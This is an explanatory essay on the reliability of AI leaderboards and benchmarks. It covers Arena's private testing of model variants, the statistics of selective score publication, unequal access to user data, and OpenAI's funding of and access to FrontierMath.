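The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks even though he accepts most of the complaints about them. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable.

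Hardt's defence depends on the difference between a score and a ranking. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he looks back at ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which researchers competed for nearly a decade. A model's accuracy on ImageNet was a poor guide to its accuracy on other photographs, but the order of the models carried over well. Researchers built another dataset, ImageNot, to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, and when they trained the main models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

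So a benchmark can still rank models correctly despite a good deal of gaming, if everyone games it about equally. If both labs in the earlier example had spent their month on tone, both models would have reached an inflated score of 1,440 and still been correctly ranked as tied.

Hardt thinks language models have weakened this protection, because each lab trains on different data and outsiders don't know what a model has already seen. A worse model may rank higher because it was trained more heavily for the test. On leaderboards that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the top models.

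His proposed remedy is to give every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. It measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they agree on half of all pairs of models. The average rose from 0.51 to 0.74, which means that two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better roughly a quarter of the time before the extra training and about an eighth of the time after it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) achieved a similar effect without a set of training examples for each task.

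All 61 models were fairly small, with fewer than 14 billion parameters, and their weights were public. Operators would struggle to apply the method to the closed models at the top of Arena, because the labs control any further training. A buyer who will use a model as it comes also cares more about how well it works now, including whatever its lab did to prepare it, than about whether benchmarks agree. In the later version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept this, and recommend ordinary testing for judging a finished product and the new method for judging what a model could do after further training.

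## Private testing and selective publication of scores

A lab can also gain points on Arena without improving a model. In private testing, Arena lets labs enter unreleased models in battles under code names and sends the results only to the lab concerned. This becomes selective publication when a lab tests several variants of a model and lets only the chosen one's score become public. That variant may have scored best because voters liked it most, but a lucky run of votes may also have raised its score. The more variants a lab enters, the more luck is likely to raise the best score.

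Most of what outsiders know about the practice comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which appeared at the end of April 2025, three weeks after the dispute over Meta's experimental version of Maverick.

### A study led by a ranked lab

Eight of the thirteen researchers who wrote the study, including the first author, Shivalika Singh, worked at Cohere or its research arm. The rest were at universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Cohere competes on Arena, and the study began with a complaint that one of its open-weight models seemed to be getting too few battles. Singh and colleagues write that they asked Arena's organisers about this in November 2024 and learned in those conversations that some labs were testing several variants in private.

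A competitor has reason both to look hard for faults and to exaggerate them. Singh and colleagues helpfully disclose Cohere's submissions and how the project started, but their figures still need to be checked against Arena's.

The study draws on 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 labs between January 2024 and April 2025. It also examines how Arena distributes data and retires models. The 2 million battles contain little information about private testing because Arena removes private battles from the data it releases. To study private testing, Singh and colleagues used a script to collect 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, at about 150 a day.

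They presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, later that year. They kept the original figures in the conference abstract but removed the names of labs. They now write that "one provider", rather than Meta, tested 27 private variants before making one model public in second place. That wording is a little misleading, because the second-place model was the experimental Maverick, and Meta published its score rather than the model itself. Singh and colleagues kept the private-testing counts and the live experiment in their conference slides.

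### Asking the models who made them

The script opened a battle and asked both models, "Who are you?" It then asked a trivial question, such as what the capital of England is, so that the answers would probably tie. Arena discards votes on conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the rankings.

Most of the code-named models identified their developer when asked. A model called "kronus" replied 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta. Singh and colleagues attributed 64 private models to ten organisations this way and could not identify another 14. On the main text leaderboard, Meta had 27 private models, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7, while OpenAI, xAI and the start-up Reka each had one or two. Meta had 16 more on the leaderboard for models that read images, bringing its total to 43, while academic labs had none.

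A model's answer about its identity is imperfect evidence. Several of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each question to another company's model, identified themselves as ChatGPT. Anyone can download and adapt Llama, and an adapted copy may still identify itself as Llama. For seven of the 27 models attributed to Meta, named "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", an identity appeared in only 18 responses in total. Without these seven, Meta would still have 20, twice as many as Google. Arena did not dispute the count in its published reply.

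The three months of data may understate other labs' private testing relative to Meta's, because they coincided with Meta's preparations for Llama 4. Singh and colleagues suspect that private testing was older and more widespread. They point to one week in November 2024 when an experimental Gemini model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook the lead on the 21st. They think Google probably could not have done this without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but Google might also have been releasing new versions every week.

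### How much luck is worth

Suppose a lab enters the same model under 27 code names. Every copy has the same true score, but each gets its own votes, so the measured scores differ by chance.

The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. If a model wins about half its battles, the standard error of its share of wins after n votes is 0.5/√n. Near even odds, each Arena point is worth about 0.00144 of the share of wins, or 0.144 percentage points. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the standard error in points:

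standard error ≈ 347/√n

The standard error of a model's score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is 10.4 points after 4,273 votes. Arena's own margins agree with this calculation. It printed ±10 for the model that led its mid-November 2026 ranking with that many votes.

A single copy has about an 84% chance of scoring less than one standard error, or 11 points, above its true score. The chance that all 27 copies stay below that level is 0.84^27, which is under 1%, so at least one copy will almost certainly score 11 or more points too high. On average, the best of 27 scores about two standard errors, or 22 points, above its true score. Singh and colleagues prove more generally that whenever chance affects scores, the best of two or more is higher, on average, than a typical one.

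A 22-point difference would change only about three votes in a hundred, but it is nearly as large as the gap between first and eighth place in the mid-November ranking.

The luck fades once the lab releases its chosen variant and new users vote on it. The new votes have no tendency to favour the model beyond its merits, so they pull the score back towards the truth. If Arena keeps the 1,000 old votes and adds 3,000 fresh ones, the old votes make up a quarter of the total and a quarter of the luck remains, about 5 points. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives these average gains from luck, in points:

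| Identical variants tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each | After 1,000 votes each, plus 3,000 fresh votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 6 |

Testing 50 variants instead of 27 adds only about 3 points at 1,000 votes, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so. Collecting more votes would help more than limiting the number of variants, unless the limit were very low.

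If Arena instead discarded the private votes and started again at release, the average gain from luck would be zero from the first day. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, a study of a related tactic in which a lab openly enters several copies of a model and benefits from whichever ranks highest. They prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps the lab whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first, because the copy gives it another chance to do so. The copy also changes the field for everyone else, which could hurt the lab, but they show that this effect is small.

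Hays and colleagues simulated new votes to measure how much an extra copy of a model could raise its rank, treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy. Models gained more on the rankings for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, where each pair of models had 30 votes or fewer. The simulation assumes perfectly consistent voters and ignores the margins of error that Arena publishes beside its ranks, so many of the places gained would have been within the margin. However, press releases that give a rank often omit the margin.

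### Choosing a variant voters really prefer

In practice a lab's variants differ. Labs usually end development with several candidates, and one may be better at mathematics while another writes more pleasantly. Singh and colleagues argue that a clear lead on Arena can decide which one a lab releases. If voters really prefer that candidate, it will keep its lead as new votes come in.

Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that about two-thirds of them lie within 20 points of their average. After 1,000 votes each, the top-scoring variant will typically be 46 points above that average. About 35 of those points reflect its higher true score, and about 11 are luck. After another 3,000 votes, the luck shrinks to about 3 points, but the other 35 remain.

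A lab with many variants can gain a lasting advantage over one that enters a single model. Singh and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two families of models. Family B was stronger on average but entered only one variant, and family A ranked higher because its lab tested several and published the best.

A reader choosing between the two released models can rely on the ranking, because voters do prefer the one from family A, but a reader who uses it to judge which lab builds better models is misled. The lasting gain is also only a gain in votes, so a lab that chose the most flattering of 27 variants would keep its lead however many people voted.

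Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation to estimate the total gain. In the current version of the paper, testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points. The original version put the gain at 100 or more, and a summary in the current version still gives about 100 points for just 10 variants.

The 50-point gain depends heavily on how much the variants differ. For the best of 20 to come out 50 points ahead, their measured scores need a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 1,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only 11 points, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between variants. Nobody outside the labs knows how large those differences are, so the simulation is better evidence that such a gain is possible than that it occurred.

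### Two experiments with Cohere's own models

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that accepts images, to see what happened on the real site. They didn't tell Arena the copies were the same. They used only two to avoid taking too much of voters' time.

Two identical copies of a model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was 21 to 22 points for the first score and 19 to 23 for the second, so the intervals overlapped. With margins that wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The gap is ordinary chance, and it supports the argument about luck because publishing only the higher-scoring copy would have placed the model four ranks higher without it being any better.

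The other experiment used two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been serious candidates for release, and each was slightly better on different tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with margins of error of 25 to 29 points and 18 to 23 points respectively, and nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the first variant. However, Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what they observed, so a typical gap may have been smaller.

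The gap between two variants also overstates what a lab gains by choosing the better one, because without private testing Cohere might have released that one anyway. Compared with picking at random, choosing the higher scorer raised the expected score by half the gap, or about 8 points for the identical copies and 19 for the different ones.

### Arena's reply

Arena, then still called LMArena, disputed much of the study within days. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the study claim by claim, including the claims about data and training, and promises some changes.

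LMArena's main statistical objection is that private testing adds little to a score. It put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, its team simulated identical submissions using real Arena data. The team argued that the original simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen, and that the width determined the result.

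Arena is right about this. The rule of thumb above gives 14 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, which is close to Arena's 11 and far from 100. The current version of Singh and colleagues' paper generates battles and fits scores to them, and its estimate is half as large.

Arena chose a favourable example in its note by assuming that every model has at least 3,000 votes. LMArena said in its reply that it had been announcing scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. At 2,000 votes, the score of the best of 27 identical variants would have been about 16 points too high on the day of the announcement, when the press was paying attention. The minimum is now 1,000 votes. Arena calls the effect "negligible", but the top two models on its leaderboard were only 7 points apart in late November 2026.

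LMArena also pointed out that the scores of Cohere's identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so there was no evidence that the copies differed. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a lab benefits from luck when it picks the highest of several scores that are too close to tell apart. The overlap would answer it only if everyone who quoted Arena treated overlapping scores as ties.

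In its best argument, LMArena wrote that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help people find the best one. The arithmetic supports the first claim, at least if "better" means winning more votes, because luck alone can't sustain a large lead. Statistical evidence can't settle whether a lab should be free to hide the 26 variants that did worse.

Simon Willison thought that Arena had avoided this question. His post *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) quotes Arena as saying that it had designed its policy to stop labs from reporting only their highest score, and that it published "the score for the model they release publicly". A lab could comply by releasing whichever variant had scored highest. Arena also hadn't followed the policy in Meta's case, since it had ranked an experimental version of Maverick that people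 couldn't download.

It is harder to establish whether all labs had an equal chance to test. LMArena says that any lab could submit any number of variants, "as long as we have capacity for it", and that large labs submitted more because they develop more. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This shows that a mid-sized lab could get access. But LMArena compared Cohere with two of the lighter users and left out Meta, whose 43 variants were nearly five times Cohere's total. Cohere had also done no private testing until it asked about the practice.

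Singh and colleagues infer from the lack of academic models that Arena told only some labs they could test several variants. But academic groups may have had nothing to test, since most don't produce a series of chatbots. A list of the requests Arena received and turned down would settle this, but neither side has published one.

LMArena also denied having an "unstated policy", saying that its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. Those rules described private testing but didn't mention testing several variants at once. LMArena tacitly conceded this in the same reply by promising that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all labs could test several variants at once.

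### How the rules changed

Under the rules in LMSYS (2024), Arena would add an unreleased model with an anonymous label and keep it in battles until its rating settled or the lab withdrew it. Arena would then share the result privately with the lab and remove the model. In 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* kept this procedure and added the promised statement that all labs may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints".

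The version of 30 April 2026 was the first to offer real protection against lucky scores. When a lab releases a model it has tested anonymously, Arena now marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release.

| Rule | 2024 | 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing several variants at once | Not mentioned | Open to all labs, within Arena's capacity | Open to all labs, within Arena's capacity |
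| Lab may withdraw an unreleased model during testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who receives an unreleased model's result | The lab | The lab | The lab |
| Warning on a score that rests on private votes | None | None | "Preliminary" |

The new warning is broader and vaguer than the one Arena had proposed. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to call a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the lab had tested more than ten models in parallel. The 2026 rule covers every model that a lab has tested anonymously, even a single variant, but sets no number of fresh votes. If a lab tested 27 identical variants with 2,000 private votes each, and the winner then received 2,000 fresh votes, luck would still inflate the winner's score by about 8 points when the proposed warning was removed.

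A warning also does not change the score. The rules do not require Arena to discard the private votes, so a preliminary score can still be too high on launch day, and a lab can quote it.

Arena is much stricter about models that are already public. Once testing begins, the lab can't pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is. A lab that wants a score for a model it will release within two weeks must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is the one the public will get. Arena removes the score if the two differ. This rule addresses the kind of substitution that caused trouble with Maverick, but it doesn't affect a lab that tests 27 variants, withdraws 26 and releases the winner unchanged.

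A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, tightens the conditions for listing a model by limiting the leaderboard to labs' own models and requiring them to be available worldwide. The rules on withdrawing an unreleased model and keeping its result private are unchanged.

### What would reduce the advantage

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every variant permanently and set a public limit on private testing, for example three variants per lab at a time. They accept that labs have good reasons to test anonymously before a release. Arena could allow for this by waiting to publish the other variants' scores until the chosen model is out.

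Willison's similar but less drastic request is for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its lab tested and their scores. Readers could then distinguish a lab whose 21 variants all did well from a lab with one high score and 20 mediocre ones. Statisticians could also estimate how much of a new score was luck, which they can't do from the best variant's score alone.

Hays and colleagues propose a way to remove the reward for entering copies of a model without detecting them. Each lab would rank its own models in advance, and Arena would not let any model score higher than one its lab ranked above it. Suppose a lab enters two copies and ranks copy 1 higher. If copy 1 scores 1,390 and copy 2 scores 1,412, Arena lowers copy 2 to 1,390. If the scores are reversed, both stand. The lab's best score is always copy 1's score, so the second copy gives the lab no extra chance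 at a lucky score.

The method relies on labs to rank their own models honestly, but they may have reasons not to. A lab might have a closed model that is slightly better than its open-weight one but has no chance of leading the overall ranking. If the lab ranks the closed model first and that model scores low by chance, the open-weight model's score drops too, and the lab could lose first place among open-weight models. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring a lab's own order once there are enough votes to separate its models clearly.

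Hays and colleagues' method also applies only to models that a lab enters publicly. A lab could still test 27 variants in private and enter only the winner, leaving no other model to rank it against. They would allow private testing, which they consider useful for finding a lab's best model, but only if Arena excludes the private votes from the public score.

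## Who gets the data that leaderboards collect

A lab that tests 27 variants on Arena can choose among their scores. Each variant also provides the lab with questions from real users and data on which answers they liked, and the lab can use both to train its next model. Labs that test fewer variants, or none, get less of this data. This is a data access asymmetry, a difference between parties in how much leaderboard data or model information each can see.

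Some labs get more data than others because their models appear in more battles. The public gets less than the labs do, because it receives only what Arena chooses to release. A lab and the operator testing it can also have different information. For example, OpenAI had seen most of the answers to a mathematics benchmark it had paid for, and operators usually can't see what is running behind the name of a closed model.

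### How much each lab receives

Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google's 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Another 41 models, which they class as fully open source because of licences such as Apache 2.0, had received 8.9%. Closed models had received the remaining 61.4%.

Singh and colleagues estimated each lab's share of the data from its share of all battles, using the counts that Arena published for each model on its leaderboard. Every battle sends the user's prompt to two models, so the roughly 3 million votes Arena had collected meant that it had delivered about 6 million prompts. By this estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about a million prompts, although the same prompt could go to both.

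Battle counts show how much data a lab could have collected, which may be more than it kept. A lab that runs a model on its own servers receives every prompt through its API, the interface that Arena's software uses to send requests. If another company hosts the model, the lab receives no prompts this way, though at the time it could ask Arena for 20% of the data on its own models. The estimate may therefore understate how far behind some open-weight labs were.

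Arena gave Cohere data from 43,729 battles under the 20% rule, while Cohere's own servers logged 567,319 requests from Arena. The logs contained the prompts but not the votes.

In its reply to the study, LMArena objected that open models had 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not the 8.8% implied by an earlier version of the paper. The 8.8% figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. By either count, closed models accounted for about 60% of battles.

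Comparing Google with 83 open-weight models also makes the treatment of open models look worse than it was. Across the study's 119 closed and 124 open models, the average closed model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one. More strikingly, Google and OpenAI together received slightly more data than all 124 open models combined.

### Why some models appear more often

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Singh and colleagues estimated these rates from the battles their script collected in early 2025. They reported the highest daily rate for any model from each lab: 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. If 60 models had shared the battles equally, each would have appeared in 3.3% of them.

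The samples were small. Reka's rate is five battles out of 151, and OpenAI's is 34 out of 100 on one day in February, when GPT-4.5 was new. A lab with many models also has more chances of an unusually high day. But neither problem could explain a tenfold difference.

Google's highest rate was for an unreleased model called "enigma", which appeared in 52 of the 152 battles collected on 31 January. Another unreleased Google model, "goblin", appeared in 36. If the two were never paired, as Arena's 2026 rules would require, one or the other appeared in 58% of those battles.

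LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever lab they come from, to give users a better experience. It added that the biggest labs often have several of the best models. Showing the best models more often makes sense for a site that people visit to use good models for free. New models also need votes quickly to narrow the margins of error on their scores.

Arena corrects for uneven sampling so that extra battles don't directly raise a model's score, but the lab still gets the extra data. A lab with a leading model receives more questions and can use them to improve the model, which may then stay among the models that Arena shows most.

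Singh and colleagues want Arena to choose the pairs of models for which another vote would reduce uncertainty the most. Arena's researchers proposed this method in 2024. Little-tested models would get more battles, but visitors would probably see more weak answers.

Private testing adds to the imbalance. When Cohere went from testing one variant to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Retirement lowers a provider's share. Between early March and late April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. Nearly 90% of open models had become inactive or officially retired, compared with 80% of closed ones. That gap is too small to explain much of the difference in data.

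### What the questions are worth

Arena's prompts help a lab prepare for future battles partly because users repeat them. In Cohere's logs, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close paraphrases. Recent prompts are more useful than an old public dataset because users' interests change. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

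The main evidence that this data can raise a score comes from a training experiment with a small Cohere model. As the share of Arena data in its training went from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Each version of the model was trained on about 166,000 examples, so the 70% version was trained on roughly 116,000 from Arena. Google and OpenAI had each received around nine times that many prompts, so Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative. They also note that a lab can benefit without training on the prompts, for example by generating synthetic data that resembles them.

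However, most of the gain came from the first 50,000 Arena examples, which raised the win rate by 19 points. The next 67,000 raised it by only 7. If larger models behave the same way, having some Arena data matters much more than having the most. The 43,729 battles that Cohere received under the 20% rule would nearly have been enough for the 30% version.

LMArena rejects the study's claim of a 112% gain, which is the same increase measured relative to the starting win rate. It says the experiment doesn't measure performance on Arena, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters.

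The number of prompts is a minor problem, because the margin of error on a 26-point gain is only about 6 points. The judge is a bigger problem, since it may have rewarded style more than people would. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard's rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation describes how existing models ranked, and by Goodhart's law it could weaken once a lab trains on Arena data.

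The experiment also didn't compare Arena's data with conversations from another chat service. If those had raised the win rate just as much, Arena's data would have no special value. Entering all three versions on Arena and letting people vote would have answered LMArena's objection directly.

### What Arena gives labs and the public

Arena's written terms have become vaguer about what labs receive. Under the policy LMArena published in 2025, a lab testing an unreleased model got the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. In the version of 30 April 2026, Arena says it shares "conversation data" from these tests to help labs improve their models, and it states no limit on how much it shares.

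| Recipient | 2025 policy | Policy of 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab testing an unreleased model | Rating, plus up to 20% of the votes | Rating, plus "conversation data" with no stated limit |
| Lab asking for data to improve its models | Battles that include its own model's answers; opponents' names may be hidden | Not mentioned |
| Public | All votes and model names behind the leaderboard from July 2025, and possibly some conversations | "A fraction" of the data |

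Without a stated limit, outsiders can no longer tell from the policy whether labs get more than 20%, though Arena could still set a limit in private contracts. Votes are valuable to a lab that already has the prompts because they show which of its answers lost, and a lab needs this kind of information to train a preference model.

The 2026 policy also guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between public models only. Up to 80% can therefore match an unreleased model against a public one, and those battles would help a lab develop a product that visitors can't yet use elsewhere. The actual share may be much lower.

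Arena now promises to release less data than it once did. In 2025 LMArena promised to release every vote behind the leaderboard, with the models' names, so that others could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, Arena promises only portions of the data. Its FAQ gives "privacy and methodological reasons" for not releasing full conversation logs. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, which can contain medical or financial details, but a weaker reason to withhold votes, since a record of two model names and a result reveals little about the voter.

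### What users agree to

Arena tells users in its FAQ that it may share their conversations in public research datasets and in "private evaluations" with labs. It promises to remove identifying details first. Readers of the FAQ would learn that labs may use the conversations to improve their models, but not that some labs receive far more of them than others.

Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, dated February 2026, users keep ownership of what they write but give Arena a permanent, irrevocable licence to use it, make money from it and pass these rights on to others. Users also accept that AI providers may use their content to develop products and may have no duty to keep it confidential.

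The FAQ's promise covers data that Arena shares after a conversation. During a battle, Arena also has to send the prompt to the companies that run the two models, and in the clause of its terms that covers this, it doesn't promise to remove personal details first. A user who pastes in a colleague's name and salary could be sending them to two companies that Arena hasn't yet identified.

The terms also forbid automated collection of data from the site, including model names. Anyone who repeated Singh and colleagues' measurement of sampling rates in the same way would break the terms.

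### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Labs can learn about a fixed test by funding it. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished math problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, and OpenAI reported a record score for its o3 model the following month. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and received many of its problems and solutions before announcing o3.

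Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the FrontierMath benchmark around the time of the o3 announcement. It didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50.

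Under its contract with OpenAI, Epoch AI could test any lab's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Other labs therefore couldn't study the problems as OpenAI could. Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It could still have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but it acknowledged that many of them hadn't known.

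In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. Because the agreement was unwritten, outsiders cannot check it. Even without training on the problems, a lab that has them could use them to choose between versions of a model or decide how long a model should spend on each question.

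A held-out test set is a better safeguard than a promise, but Epoch AI was still finishing its set of 50 held-out problems in January 2025, after o3 had set its record. The economist Paul Romer raised a further objection in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, but the company was to receive the statements of the 50 problems, and its staff could have worked out the solutions themselves.

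### What the held-out problems reveal

Epoch AI has since been much more open. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the easier part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, which has research-level problems, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself, which largely meets Romer's objection for that tier.

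Epoch AI also reports separate scores for the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI has and those held out from it, as in *FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5 Pro and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* for GPT-5.2 Pro. For Tiers 1 to 3, "held out" means that OpenAI has the problem but not the solution.

| Model and problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solution | Solved when Epoch AI held it out |
|---|---|---|
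| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should have done better on the problems it had. In Tier 4 they did worse each time, probably because the held-out problems happened to be easier. In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points better where OpenAI had the solutions, but Epoch AI notes that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap is statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the margin of error on the held-out score alone is about 13 points.

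The results show no sign of large-scale cheating, but they don't rule out a small advantage. Comparing the same gaps for a model from another lab, such as Google, would help, because that lab has neither set of solutions. If Google's model also did better on the held-out part of Tier 4, the difference would come from the problems rather than from OpenAI's access.

To test a closed model, an operator has to send even held-out problems to the lab's servers, though not the solutions. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the 20 held-out problems passed through OpenAI's systems. To use them, the lab would have to find them among its ordinary traffic, which a determined lab could do.

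Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Other labs and most mathematicians could not inspect these problems for a year and a half, while OpenAI could check most of them against their solutions. According to the new version's page, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

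Epoch AI has also started using unsolved problems. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, in a form that a computer can check. There is no answer key at the start for a sponsor to see. A lab could still gain an advantage by solving a problem privately with far more computing power and then training its model on the proof.

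### Behind a lab's interface

Operators also lack some information about the models they test. When Arena tests a closed model, it sends a prompt to the lab's API and gets an answer back, but it can't see which program wrote the answer. The lab might route easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a large one. It might also change the model during the test or give Arena's requests more computing time than customers' requests get.

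Suppose a lab's large model wins 60% of its battles against a typical rival and its small model wins 45%. If the lab sends 80% of its customers' questions to the small model and the rest to the large one, customers get a service that would win 48% of the time. If it sends all of Arena's questions to the large model, the product will score about 84 points higher than the service customers get would. Nobody could detect the difference from the votes, since every answer on Arena would be genuine.

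Singh and colleagues warn that nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers can use, but they don't document any lab secretly routing questions to another model. Arena's experimental systems, which passed questions to other companies' models, show that such routing is technically easy.

LMArena's 2025 policy dealt with part of this problem. A company offering a service built on other labs' models had to disclose which models it used and keep the service unchanged while it was on the leaderboard. This rule didn't apply to a lab's own API, and the April 2026 policy doesn't include it. That policy does require labs to keep a public model's API available for at least 30 days after launch. It also lets a lab choose the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), which may differ from the ones used in the lab's own products.

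Arena could look for special treatment by opening an ordinary customer account and sending the same prompts through it. A large difference between the answers would be suspicious, but a small one would be harder to interpret because models often answer the same question differently. With an open-weight model, anyone can run the published version and compare.

### How much access outsiders need

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, have the same difficulty. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for them. It responds partly to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

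| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the lab | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers ("black-box") | Minimal | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word ("grey-box") | Substantial | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Examine the model's full internal workings and train it further ("white-box") | Comprehensive | Major leaps in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

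The time evaluators have to test a model also matters. Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their paper describes options ranging from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

Arena normally has black-box access (AL1) to closed models. AL3 access would be excessive for ranking how well models answer questions, and it would create new risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak a lab's secrets or carry knowledge from one lab to another. Even grey-box access can reveal details of a model's size and design. Labs would have good reason to worry about giving such access to a company that also sells evaluations to their competitors.

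To detect routing, an operator needs information about the service more than access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues list how a lab has configured a model for release among the information that evaluators could receive. A leaderboard operator could ask labs for a short version, covering the models behind the name, the system prompt, the computing time allowed per answer and any changes during testing. Labs could still give false information, but customers and operators would have specific written claims to check.

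## Funding, conflicts of interest and independence

Arena's customers include the labs that send it their models, and the two firms that led its latest funding round have both invested in labs. An operator in this position has a conflict of interest, meaning a secondary interest, such as revenue or shares, that could influence its judgement. The conflict exists whether or not the operator has treated anyone unfairly. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when someone sues that company, even if she would have ruled fairly, because the losing side couldn't tell whether she had.

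By this definition, nearly every leaderboard operator has a conflict of interest. How strong the conflict is and whom it favours matter more than whether one exists.

### Five ties between operators and labs

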